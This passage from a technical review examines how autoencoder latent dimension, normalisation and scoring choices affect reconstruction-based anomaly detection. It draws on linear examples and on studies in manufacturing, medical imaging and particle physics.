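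Adding a second latent value removes the second feature from the error, leaving only the third. Only 5% of normal inputs have a third feature further than 0.196 from zero, while B's values centre on 0.5, so the autoencoder catches almost every B. With three latent values, it copies all inputs perfectly, so every error is zero and the errors can't be used to rank inputs.

Raising the latent dimension therefore takes normal variation that could hide an anomaly out of the reconstruction error, but it also takes out any anomaly in the newly included direction. No latent dimension lets the autoencoder detect both A and B. The elliptic envelope detects both because each shift adds 25 to a squared distance that exceeds 7.81 for only 5% of normal inputs. This comparison favours the envelope because the data are exactly Gaussian.

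### Scoring the code as well as the error

An engineer can detect anomalies like A by also checking whether the latent code is unusual. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) defines two statistics that engineers commonly use when monitoring industrial processes with PCA. Hotelling's *T*² is the squared Mahalanobis distance within the PCA subspace, and *Q* is the squared error outside it. In the three-variance example, if a monitor with two latent values set each threshold at a 2.5% false-positive rate, the two alarms together would flag 4.9% of normal inputs and more than 99% of both A and B.

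*OperAItor* (2026) describes such a monitor for simulated chemical plants. The monitor fits PCA to 3,040 samples of normal operation, each with 42 features, including process measurements and controller outputs. It confirms a fault when *T*² or *Q* exceeds its threshold for three samples in a row.

*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) uses the robust statistics term "good leverage point" for a point that is far from the other data within the subspace but close to the subspace itself. Anomaly A is one. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that such points are good because they can make the fitted subspace more accurate, but this doesn't help an operator who needs an alarm.

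Points that are far away both inside and outside the subspace are called "bad leverage points". In training data, they tilt the principal components towards themselves. Anomalies that lie only outside the subspace can have a similar effect if there are enough of them. Suppose we add 5 to the third feature of some training inputs in the three-variance example. If these anomalies make up 4% of the data, the variance of that feature rises to 0.97, still below the second feature's 1, so an autoencoder with two latent values still leaves the third feature out of its code and catches them. At 5%, the variance is 1.20, so the third feature replaces the second in the code. The autoencoder then reconstructs the anomalies' shift perfectly, and recall falls from nearly 100% to 5%.

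### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder can have zero error on points arbitrarily far from all its training data. They call this out-of-bounds reconstruction. Let *V* be the matrix whose *d* columns are the first *d* principal components, each with a length of 1. With inputs as rows and the mean subtracted, the autoencoder turns an input *x* into the code *xV* and rebuilds it as *xVV*ᵀ. A slightly simplified version of the proof has three steps:

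1. Pick any code *c* and decode it to get the point *a* = *cV*ᵀ.
2. Feed *a* back into the autoencoder. The result is *aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ. Since *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix, this equals *cV*ᵀ, which is *a* itself. Every point in the subspace therefore has zero error.
3. Choose a direction within the subspace and find the training point furthest along it. Start from that point's projection onto the subspace and move a further distance *δ* in the same direction. All the training data now lie at least *δ* behind the new point, which still has zero error.

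*δ* can be arbitrarily large, and the problem occurs even when the training data are clean. In the three-variance example with two latent values, the input (3000, 0, 0) is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean on its first feature, yet its reconstruction error is zero. The average normal input has an error of 0.0033.

A range check on each feature would catch such extreme inputs but not the pump reading at (25, 25), whose speed and current are both within the normal range.

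### Nonlinear autoencoders

Nonlinear layers let the learned manifold curve to fit the data, but it may still extend beyond them. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is linear across any region where the same units have positive input. Far enough out in any direction, that set of units stops changing, so the network behaves like a linear autoencoder from there on.

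Bouman and Heskes illustrate this with training points whose two features are equal. An autoencoder with one ReLU unit can reconstruct these points perfectly if the unit is active for all of them. It then reconstructs (*c*, *c*) perfectly for any *c* above the training values too. As *c* decreases below them, the unit eventually becomes inactive and the error grows.

They also trained small ReLU autoencoders with one latent value on artificial data with two features. For a single Gaussian cluster of 100 points, they found an area well outside the data where reconstruction was near-perfect, with lower errors than in much of the cluster itself. Data along a curved band produced even larger areas like this, and a bigger network with up to 100 units per layer did not remove them.

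For two clusters, another low-error area appeared in the gap between them. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) attributes this kind of failure to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. As the code moves from one cluster's values to the other's, the decoded point moves continuously and must cross the gap. In the paper's own example with two clusters and one latent value, anomalies halfway between the clusters had smaller errors than some normal points. Autoencoders are therefore weak at detecting enclosed anomalies, even when no extrapolation is involved.

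Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very high and very low inputs, reduce the problem but do not remove it. In Bouman and Heskes' experiment with one cluster, a sigmoid autoencoder's low-error area ended close to the outermost data points. With two clusters, a band across the gap between them still had lower errors than many, but not all, normal points. Sigmoid units are also harder to use in deep networks, because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers.

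The same failures occur with images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with two latent values on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from the MNIST dataset. They decoded a grid of codes into artificial images and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt each one. The image decoded from (−4.2, −5.2) shared some features with the training digits but did not resemble any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. These values must be sums over all pixels, since a mean squared error cannot exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

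A second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, gave an error of 0.022 for an image that mixed the two shapes, far below the lowest training error of 1.61. However, one low-error area at the edge of the 1s was not a fault, because it produced a 1 drawn diagonally, which is rare but reasonable to accept as normal.

Bouman and Heskes caution that these failures appeared in only some runs, depending on the digits chosen as normal and the random seed that set the network's initial weights. Sometimes a low-error area disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. An engineer without examples of future anomalies therefore cannot tell whether a particular network will fail this way.

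The experiment shows that such images exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Bouman and Heskes searched for them by decoding latent codes, so every image they tested was on the learned manifold. An attacker could run the same search to find inputs that escape detection. The risk from accidental anomalies depends on how often they fall in such areas, which only tests on real anomalies can measure. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching every trained autoencoder for these areas before using it. A grid search is practical for codes with two values, and they suggest gradient-based optimisation for larger codes.

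### Copying as a rival explanation

Some researchers instead think reconstruction error fails because the network learns to copy its input, so it reconstructs normal and anomalous inputs equally well. Copying does happen when the code is large. The linear autoencoder with three latent values copied all three features, and Yoon and colleagues found that a nonlinear autoencoder with three latent values for two features nearly did the same. If copying is the cause, a smaller code would fix it. Cai and colleagues show that a small enough code prevents copying, and the next section covers their experiments.

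A small code does not prevent all failures, though. Bouman and Heskes' autoencoder had only two latent values, yet it still rebuilt images that were not digits. It could not have copied them, because two numbers cannot hold 784 arbitrary pixels. The network compressed its inputs as intended, but its learned manifold included anomalous points.

In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated data for its detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. With eight features and six latent values, the autoencoder's AUROC was close to chance. Results were similar with five, four, three or two latent values.

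Yoon and colleagues add another cause, which they call compositionality. They trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits. It could not rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned to copy any input, but it did rebuild an all-black image, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. They suggest that the autoencoder rebuilds each part of an image separately and cannot detect whether the parts belong together. Its AUROC was only 0.523 and 0.761 on two sets of images made from pieces of digits. Dependency anomalies pose a similar problem.

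### Normalised autoencoders

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent these failures, because it lowers the error on the training data and ignores the error everywhere else. Yoon and colleagues change this by treating the autoencoder as a model of probability. Their normalised autoencoder gives an input *x* with reconstruction error *s(x)* the probability density

*p(x)* = exp(−*s(x)*/*T*) / *Ω*

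The temperature *T* sets how quickly the density falls as the error rises. The constant *Ω* is the integral of exp(−*s(x)*/*T*) over all possible inputs, so that the total probability is 1. Training then maximises the probability of the training data, which means minimising

(average error on the training data)/*T* + log *Ω*

The first term is the ordinary training objective. The second grows when the error is low anywhere, including where there is no data, so it penalizes the network for every region it reconstructs well unnecessarily.

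Computing *Ω* directly is impractical for images, but training needs only its gradient. Each training step has two parts:

1. Draw artificial inputs from the model's current distribution. These are mostly inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds well.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the error on real training inputs and raise it on the artificial ones.

When the artificial inputs have the same distribution as the training data, the two adjustments cancel out and the network stops changing.

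The artificial inputs come from a random walk that tends to move towards lower errors. A short walk that starts from the training data rarely reaches a distant low-error area, so training doesn't remove that area. Yoon and colleagues instead start with a walk through the latent codes, looking for codes whose decoded inputs the autoencoder rebuilds well. They then decode the result and continue the walk in input space. This resembles Bouman and Heskes' search for failures, except that training then removes the failures found.

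Yoon and colleagues tested the method by training detectors on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. They repeated this for every digit.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Digit 1 as anomaly | Digit 9 as anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.677 | 0.131 | 0.537 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.839 | 0.391 | 0.721 |
| Normalised, walks start from training data | 0.679 | 0.098 | 0.500 |
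| Normalised, walks start from latent codes | 0.955 | 0.919 | 0.934 |

The variational autoencoder, which pushes its codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, did best among the existing methods. The ordinary autoencoder's AUROC of 0.131 for the digit 1 is far below chance, so it rebuilt most of the unfamiliar 1s better than the familiar digits. The normalised autoencoder corrected this only when its random walks started from latent codes. On colour photographs, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, it similarly raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.175 to 0.920.

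Yoon and colleagues prove that normalisation turns a linear autoencoder with at least as many latent values as features into an ordinary Gaussian model fitted to the data. Its reconstruction error is then proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance. The elliptic envelope also scores inputs by this distance, but it estimates the mean and covariance robustly.

In the three-variance example with *T* = 0.02, such an autoencoder leaves about 3% of any deviation in the first feature unreconstructed, 10% in the second and all of it in the third. Anomaly A's shift of 15 and anomaly B's shift of 0.5 each leave a residual of 0.5, so they get equal scores and the detector catches 99.3% of each. An ordinary linear autoencoder with three latent values could not rank the inputs at all.

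Training is slow because each random walk takes dozens of steps, and one pass through MNIST took 10 minutes on a single graphics processor. Scoring a new input, however, is as fast as with an ordinary autoencoder. Results also depended heavily on design choices. In tests with the digit 9 as the anomaly, AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.662 when Yoon and colleagues no longer restricted the codes to the surface of a sphere, and to 0.552 when they skipped first training the network as an ordinary autoencoder. They chose their settings using a separate set of unusual images, which an engineer may not have.

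### The Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration found that normalised autoencoders can fail during training without any visible sign. Its data were jets, sprays of particles from collisions. The normal jets came from simulated pairs of top quarks, and the anomalies were "semivisible" jets, a hypothetical kind in which some of the particles are undetectable dark matter.

An ordinary autoencoder's detection AUROC improved early in training, then fell to about 0.5 even as its reconstruction error on the normal training jets kept falling.

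In practice, training the normalised autoencoder minimises the average error on real inputs minus the average error on artificial ones. The network can lower this difference without limit by making the artificial errors ever larger, and eventually both errors diverged. The CMS Collaboration stopped the divergence by penalising a difference between the two averages in either direction. But after about 4,000 passes through the data, AUROC began to fall even though the difference stayed near zero, because the low-error region had spread beyond the normal jets.

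The CMS Collaboration compared the inputs themselves using the Wasserstein distance, because comparing average errors could not reveal this. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of points is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. The distance between real and artificial jets rose when AUROC began to fall. Researchers can therefore use it to decide when to stop training, without any labelled anomalies.

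The Wasserstein normalised autoencoder uses this distance as its training objective. Its training was stable, and detection was best where the distance was smallest. Across a range of hypothetical jets, it performed as well as or better than the earlier normalised autoencoders. Retraining from different random weights changed AUROC by less than 0.02. The method worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not need a small code to prevent it from copying its input.

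It also reduced complexity bias, in which simple anomalies get low errors because they are easy to compress. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) gives an example from earlier research. An autoencoder trained on common jets from quarks and gluons can flag the more complex jets from top quarks, but one trained on top-quark jets is poor at flagging the common ones. When trained on semivisible jets, the Wasserstein version could flag top-quark jets as anomalous.

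Calculating the distance takes about 90% of the training time and can make training up to ten times slower than training a normalised autoencoder. The number of points needed for an accurate estimate rises steeply with the number of features. With eight features, halving the estimation error can take 256 times as many points. The CMS Collaboration suggests an approximation for data with many features, but it reports results only for data with eight features. It also warns that anomalies in the training data would still reduce performance.

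### Low density depends on the coordinates

Normalised autoencoders give high errors to inputs where the probability density is low. Using these errors to detect anomalies assumes that low density makes an input anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even knowing the exact density is not enough to identify anomalies, because density depends on how the data are represented.

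If a reversible function *f* converts a measurement *x* to a new scale, the density on the new scale is

*p*_new(*f(x)*) = *p*_old(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

Density falls where *f* stretches the scale and rises where it squeezes points together. Amram and colleagues give an example with a quantity *y* and its square root *z*, which contain the same information. If *y* has the density exp(−*y*), its most likely value is zero, but the density of *z* is 2*z* exp(−*z*²), which is zero at that point. A reading of *y* = 0.001 is therefore among the highest-density readings on the *y* scale. On the *z* scale, less than 2% of readings have a lower density, so a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag it.

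Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a reversible transformation can spread any distribution evenly over a cube, where every point has the same density. Another transformation can change the densities so that the points rank in any chosen order, including the reverse of the original. They argue that a perfect detector should give the same answer for the same object however someone records it, and no method based on density alone can do that. The choice of features and scales is therefore part of the definition of an anomaly. The CMS Collaboration, for example, transformed its jet features to follow a normal distribution before training.

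Changing a feature's units does not change how inputs rank by density, because it divides every density by the same constant, but it can change how they rank by ordinary reconstruction error. If the third feature in the three-variance example is a length in metres, recording it in centimetres raises its variance from 0.01 to 100. An autoencoder with two latent values then keeps the first and third features in its code, and recall for B drops from 99.9% to 5%. Rescaling every feature to a variance of 1 would remove the dependence on units, but all directions in this example would then have equal variance, so PCA could not determine which ones to keep.

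Yoon and colleagues avoid part of the problem by focusing on inputs whose density is exactly zero. Reversible transformations do not change which inputs have zero density. For instance, images of house numbers have zero density under a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, whatever the image format. But this definition excludes many anomalies that matter in practice. A Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so neither A nor B would count as an anomaly.

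The ratio of two densities also stays the same under such transformations, because the factor |*f*′(*x*)| cancels. Amram and colleagues therefore prefer, where possible, to train a classifier to separate a sample that may contain anomalies from a sample of normal data. This requires enough similar anomalies for the classifier to learn from, so it cannot replace a detector that has to flag a single unusual input.

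## Experiments that vary the latent dimension

In a linear autoencoder, each extra latent dimension removes one direction from the reconstruction error, so an anomaly in that direction no longer adds to the error. No such rule exists for nonlinear networks, so researchers train the same network with several latent dimensions and compare the results. Most studies report only AUROC or average precision, but two manufacturing studies also report recall.

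### Recall in two manufacturing studies

In automated fibre placement, a robot lays narrow strips of carbon fibre side by side to build parts such as aircraft panels. In *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement*, Ghamisi, Charter and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders to find defects in depth maps of the surface. They had only 42 defect-free surfaces, so they cut each one into overlapping windows of 32 × 32 pixels, which gave 27,406 normal training samples. The test windows came from two other surfaces, both with defects.

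They tried latent dimensions from 1 to 128. Reconstruction error fell as the code grew, but AUROC peaked at a moderate size. They published detailed results for three sizes:

| Latent dimension | AUROC | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.810 | 0.922 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.5% |
| 128 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 6% |

The last column is estimated from the precision, the recall and the best network's accuracy of 98.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 40% of the test windows were abnormal.

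With 2 latent values, the network reconstructed even normal windows badly and missed 19% of the abnormal ones. With 128, it reconstructed many defects well and missed 7%. With 16, it missed 2.4%. Ghamisi and colleagues write that reconstruction error from the 128-value network cannot separate the two classes accurately, but this seems inconsistent with its AUROC of 0.978.

These figures are probably optimistic. Ghamisi and colleagues chose each threshold using the test data, and many windows show the same defect because neighbouring windows overlap. Defects are also much rarer in production. If only 1% of windows were abnormal, precision would fall to about 65% with 16 latent values and 14% with 128.

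In *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals*, Zeleny and Gawron (2026) looked for chatter, a harmful vibration of the cutting tool, in public recordings from a lathe. They turned each 2.5-second recording into an image that shows how strong each frequency was at each moment. The table gives means over several splits of the data, with the standard deviation for recall.

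| Latent dimension | Recall | Precision | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.703 ± 0.361 | 0.613 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.539 ± 0.350 | 0.597 | 0.824 |
| 32 | 0.939 ± 0.052 | 0.658 | 0.860 |
| 64 | 0.925 ± 0.104 | 0.659 | 0.849 |

Recall ranges from 0.54 to 0.94, yet the area under the precision-recall curve hardly changes. The networks therefore ranked the recordings about equally well, and the threshold probably caused the difference in recall. A threshold that suits one set of machining runs can be too high for another, which sharply lowers recall on that split. The dip at 16 latent values may also be partly chance, because a later evaluation with the same number gave a recall of 0.657.

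How the error is combined into a score sometimes matters more than the latent dimension. On a second data set, from a gear-cutting machine, Zeleny and Gawron kept the latent dimension at 16 and divided each image into five time segments. Scoring each image by its highest segment error, instead of the mean squared error over the whole image, raised recall from 0.500 to 0.909. Chatter in this data set is brief, so averaging over the whole image dilutes the error it causes. The same change brought no consistent gain on the lathe recordings.

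### The case for a small code

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, use information theory to argue for small codes. They treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan with a lesion added. An ideal autoencoder would output the healthy scan, so the reconstruction error would be the lesion alone.

Their argument uses entropy, written *H*, which is the average number of bits needed to describe something. The mutual information *I* between an image and its code is the number of bits that the code provides about the image. An ideal code meets two conditions:

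- *I*(normal image; code) = *H*(normal image), so the code contains everything needed to rebuild a healthy scan.
- *I*(abnormal image; code) = *H*(normal image), so the code contains nothing about the lesion.

Ordinary training rewards only the first condition. A code with spare capacity can also carry information about lesions, so Cai and colleagues recommend reducing the code's entropy until it matches the entropy of normal images. The simplest way is to lower the latent dimension. If normal images vary more, the code needs more capacity.

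The latent dimension controls entropy only indirectly, because even one real number can in principle hold unlimited information. Bouman and Heskes also showed with their two-value code that a decoder can produce abnormal images even from a small code.

Cai and colleagues also examine whether an autoencoder can learn to copy every input. In their network, a layer of *D* = 1,024 values comes just before the code and another of the same size just after it. If the connections between these layers are linear, with weight matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂, copying requires

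*W*₁*W*₂ = the *D* × *D* identity matrix

This equation sets *D*² conditions, while the two matrices contain 2*Dd* adjustable weights. From these counts, Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible if *d* is below *D*/2. It is also impossible for any larger *d* below *D*, because the product of the two matrices has rank at most *d*, while the identity matrix has rank *D*. But a network that cannot copy every input may still reconstruct a particular lesion.

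In a test on chest X-rays, reconstruction error fell as the latent dimension grew, but stopped improving beyond 512. Even then, abnormal images had higher errors than normal ones, so the network had not learned to copy everything.

### Results on medical images

Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders on healthy images of 64 × 64 pixels from four data sets, with latent dimensions from 1 to 128. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MedIAnomaly*, extended the experiment to seven. Neither paper reports recall. The AUROC values were:

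| Data set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (chest X-rays) | 0.665 | 0.675 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.675 | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.605 |
| VinDr-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.594 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.564 | 0.525 | 0.490 | 0.486 |
| LAG (retinas) | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.833 | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.760 |
| Brain Tumor (MRI) | 0.366 | 0.473 | 0.708 | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.865 |
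| BraTS2021 (MRI) | 0.728 | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.810 | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| ISIC2018 (skin) | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.678 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.758 |
| Camelyon16 (tissue slides) | 0.339 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.361 | 0.368 | 0.346 | 0.317 | 0.301 |

The best latent dimension was 4 for the chest X-rays and retinas, and 16 or 32 for the brain scans. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to greater variation among healthy brain scans, which show different slices of the brain as well as different people.

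The effect of a poorly chosen latent dimension on AUROC also depends on the data set. On Brain Tumor, AUROC is far below chance with a latent dimension of 1 but close to its best with 128. On VinDr-CXR, it is below chance with 64 or 128 but close to its best with 1. However, doubling or halving the best latent dimension lowers AUROC by at most 0.054 on any of the seven data sets.

On ISIC2018, AUROC is highest with 128 latent values, which is an exception to the case for small codes. *MedIAnomaly* suggests that the type of anomaly explains this. Disease changes part of an otherwise normal image in the X-rays, retinas and brain scans, whereas the anomalies in ISIC2018 are different categories of skin lesion, so the main subject of the image is unfamiliar. A larger code may help the network rebuild normal lesions without helping it rebuild unfamiliar ones.

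Only one data set supports this explanation so far. Camelyon16 also has anomalies that affect the whole image, but the autoencoder failed on it at every latent size. *MedIAnomaly* calls the two types of anomaly "local" and "global", referring to how much of the image is abnormal rather than how far a point lies from the normal data.

Both the size and the arrangement of the code affect detection. When *MedIAnomaly* replaced the 16-value code with a 4 × 4 grid, in which each value describes one region of the image, AUROC on Brain Tumor fell from 0.859 to 0.551. A grid gives each region the same share of the code, even if some regions contain much more detail than others.

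Cai and colleagues also report that a plain autoencoder with the best latent dimension outperforms more complex designs. The comparison is uneven because they used the test labels to choose the plain autoencoder's dimension but left the other designs at 16. When all the designs had a latent dimension of 16, one that builds its codes from stored normal examples had an AUROC of 0.696 on RSNA, compared with 0.675 for the plain autoencoder.

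Changing the measure of error had a larger effect than changing the code size. With 16 latent values, *MedIAnomaly* replaced the pixel-by-pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a network trained on ordinary photographs extracts from the input and its reconstruction. AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.875 on RSNA, well above the best result in the table, but fell from 0.745 to 0.684 on ISIC2018.

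### Autoencoders without a bottleneck

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, reach the opposite conclusion to Cai and colleagues. They removed the bottleneck by making the code at least as large as the input or by adding skip connections, which carry data from the encoder's layers to the decoder without passing through the code. The table shows the AUROC of their plain autoencoders.

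| Data | Small code | Large code | Small code, skip connections | Large code, skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR photographs, with SVHN house numbers as anomalies | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| FashionMNIST clothing, with MNIST digits as anomalies | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.858 |
| Eight tabular data sets (ODDS) | 0.819 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.848 |
| Hydraulic test rig (ZeMA) | 0.879 | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.908 |
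| Forged metal parts (STRATH) | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.819 |

Perfect copying would have reduced every AUROC to 0.5, so none of these networks learned it. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the networks' nonlinearity, a penalty on large weights, and training on small batches discourage copying.

Enlarging the code without adding skip connections made little difference. On the two pairs of image sets, this is largely because each network has a layer of only 100 units on either side of the code. The smallest code for a CIFAR image had 307 values, a tenth of the image's 3,072, so the 100-unit layers were the narrowest part of the network at every code size. Skip connections had a much larger effect, possibly because they let data bypass these layers.

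The tabular networks give a fairer test of code size, because their other layers were four times as wide as the input. Enlarging the code in these networks raised mean AUROC from 0.819 to 0.833, but this difference is about as large as the standard error of each figure, so the larger code showed no clear benefit and no measurable harm.

Several differences help to reconcile these results with the medical ones:

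- Yong and Brintrup did not test very small codes. Their smallest had a tenth as many values as the input. The largest code in the medical table has 3% as many values as the image has pixels, and a code of 4 has 0.1%.
- Their image anomalies came from a different data set, so the whole picture was unfamiliar. ISIC2018 also favoured larger codes, whereas most of the medical anomalies were small changes to a normal image.
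- They used other forms of regularisation. Their best result on CIFAR, an AUROC of 0.849, came from averaging the errors of ten networks with skip connections. The same kind of average reached only 0.696 with a bottleneck.

Other design choices can matter even more. On the same pair of image sets, Yoon and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.175.

Some networks use a different constraint that keeps extra width from hurting detection. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes an autoencoder that clips code values falling outside certain intervals. On three data sets, with widths from 5 to 300, AUROC levelled off well below a width of 200. As the width grew, the autoencoder reconstructed normal inputs more accurately, while its mean error on anomalies remained high.

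Experiments on particle collisions show both patterns. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compares codes of 4, 8 and 12 values, with five networks of each size. As the code grew, the ordinary autoencoder's training loss fell, but it generally detected anomalies less well, and its results varied more between networks. Larger codes were less of a problem for a spiking autoencoder, whose units communicate in pulses.

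In *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection* (2025), an autoencoder reconstructed ordinary collisions almost perfectly once it had about 20 latent dimensions. The paper also tests Deep SVDD, which has no decoder and scores an input by the distance between its code and a centre. Deep SVDD's sensitivity to new particles hardly depended on the latent dimension.

### Scoring a high-dimensional code

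A detector with a large code can also score the code itself. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often works poorly with an ordinary variational autoencoder. With 128 latent values, pulling the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution leaves them close to the surface of a sphere, with almost any two nearly at right angles. The codes are then all about the same distance apart, so a code's distance from its nearest neighbours is little help in judging whether the input is normal.

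To solve this, they keep the large code but add a training penalty on its angles, which gathers the normal codes into one small area of the sphere. The anomaly score is a new code's average distance from its nearest training codes. Anomalies tend to land in emptier areas, further from the normal codes.

Ascárate and colleagues summarise their earlier paper, in which the penalty raised AUROC from about 0.66 to 0.76 on images from a Mars rover and from about 0.74 to 0.79 on unusual galaxies. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and the similar images of CIFAR-100 as anomalies, the penalty lowered the false-positive rate at 95% recall by about 30 percentage points.

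The strength of the penalty involves a trade-off similar to the one for code size. If the penalty is too weak, normal and anomalous codes both stay scattered, and if it is too strong, they crowd together. These experiments do not show that a larger code improves reconstruction error as an anomaly score.

How well such scores work may also depend on the data. *MedIAnomaly* applied a one-class SVM to the codes of an ordinary autoencoder and found that normal and abnormal medical images overlapped too much to separate.

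A small code can make a simple score effective. *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC* (2026) uses codes whose values have fixed upper and lower limits. When the code is small, an unusual collision pushes one or more values to a limit, so the most extreme value is a good anomaly score. A larger code spreads the same signal over more values and weakens it.

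### Choosing a dimension without labelled anomalies

An engineer without labelled anomalies has to choose the latent dimension using only normal data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not do this, since they found the best dimension by looking at test results. Three rules of thumb use only normal data, but the evidence for each is limited.

One way to choose the latent dimension is to run PCA and count how many components explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 95% or 99%. *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders* (2018) uses this count together with the reconstruction loss, and avoids tuning on known particles because the search is for unknown ones. A check on top-quark jets supported the choice, but it covered only one kind of anomaly.

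PCA can overestimate the code size needed when the data lie on a curved surface, because it needs extra linear directions to cover the curve. *Learning the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Trajectories* (2026) studies the motion of a simulated chain of masses joined by nonlinear springs. When the nonlinearity was strong enough, PCA gave 4 to 6 dimensions, substantially more than the autoencoder needed.

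A second rule is to estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Many estimators count the neighbours within a given radius of a point. Doubling the radius multiplies this count by about 2 to the power of the intrinsic dimension, which is four for a flat surface and eight for a three-dimensional volume.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension can vary widely between estimators. In one comparison in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), estimates from 5,000 points ranged from 5.5 to 43.8. The paper also trains autoencoders on individual MNIST digits to find the smallest code with a low reconstruction error, trying sizes between 13 and 31 because several estimators gave values in that range.

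Even a correct estimate of the intrinsic dimension may be too small for an autoencoder's latent dimension. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, since a single angle describes each of them. But a continuous encoder with one latent value must give some different points the same code, so the autoencoder needs two values to reconstruct the whole circle accurately. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports earlier work in which reconstructions likewise got worse before the code had shrunk to the intrinsic dimension. It therefore first trains a network with 64 latent values, estimates the intrinsic dimension of the resulting codes, and then trains a second network with that many latent values.

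A third rule is to plot the error on held-out normal data against the latent dimension and look for an elbow, the point after which the error falls much more slowly. *FiGuRO* (2026) describes a version of this rule, called the loss cliff, as a standard way to roughly estimate the smallest adequate latent dimension.

The elbow is usually a better choice than the lowest point on the curve. *FALCON-C* (2026) uses an autoencoder to look for attacks in network traffic between vehicles. Reconstruction error improved little beyond 10 latent values, but the paper uses 41 because the average error was lowest there. That average came from only a few networks of each size, so the minimum could easily be due to chance.

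None of these rules uses information about the anomalies. In the three-variance example, the explained-variance rule gives two latent values at either 95% or 99%, and with two the autoencoder catches anomaly B but misses A. The elbow is at one latent value, where the autoencoder misses almost all of both A and B. *Challenges for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2021) reports the same difficulty with variational autoencoders. The settings that worked best for jets from top quarks were not the best for jets from W bosons.

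Choosing the latent dimension with the lowest validation error works even worse. The error tends to keep falling as the dimension grows, so this rule favours large dimensions. In the fibre-placement experiment, it would have led to a dimension of 128, with a recall of 0.929, instead of 16, with a recall of 0.976. On the RSNA chest X-rays, it would have led to the largest dimension in the table, with an AUROC of 0.605 instead of 0.729.

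In *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) trained variational autoencoders on brain scans of healthy people, with 20, 64 or 256 latent values. They also varied *β*, which controls how strongly training pushes the latent values towards a standard Gaussian. To create anomalies with known locations, they altered healthy scans to simulate the reduced brain activity seen in Alzheimer's disease. The least constrained models, with many latent values and a low *β*, reconstructed healthy scans best but were worst at locating the anomalies.

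With 64 latent values, raising *β* from 1 to 50 increased the error on healthy scans by about 11%. Average precision, calculated over the small volumes that make up each scan, also rose, from 0.48 to 0.56, so choosing the model with the lowest error on healthy scans would have given the worst detector.

Senellart and colleagues found a better compromise with a sparse variational autoencoder. During training, it adds more noise to latent values that contribute little to reconstruction, so the decoder relies on them less. This in effect adjusts the size of the code. The model also reached an average precision of 0.56, but its error on healthy scans was only about 5% above the lowest.

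The gain did not appear in a test with 50 real Alzheimer's patients and 50 healthy people. The task was to tell patients from healthy people, not to locate abnormal areas, and every model had an AUROC of about 0.81.

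## Experiments with anomalies of a known type

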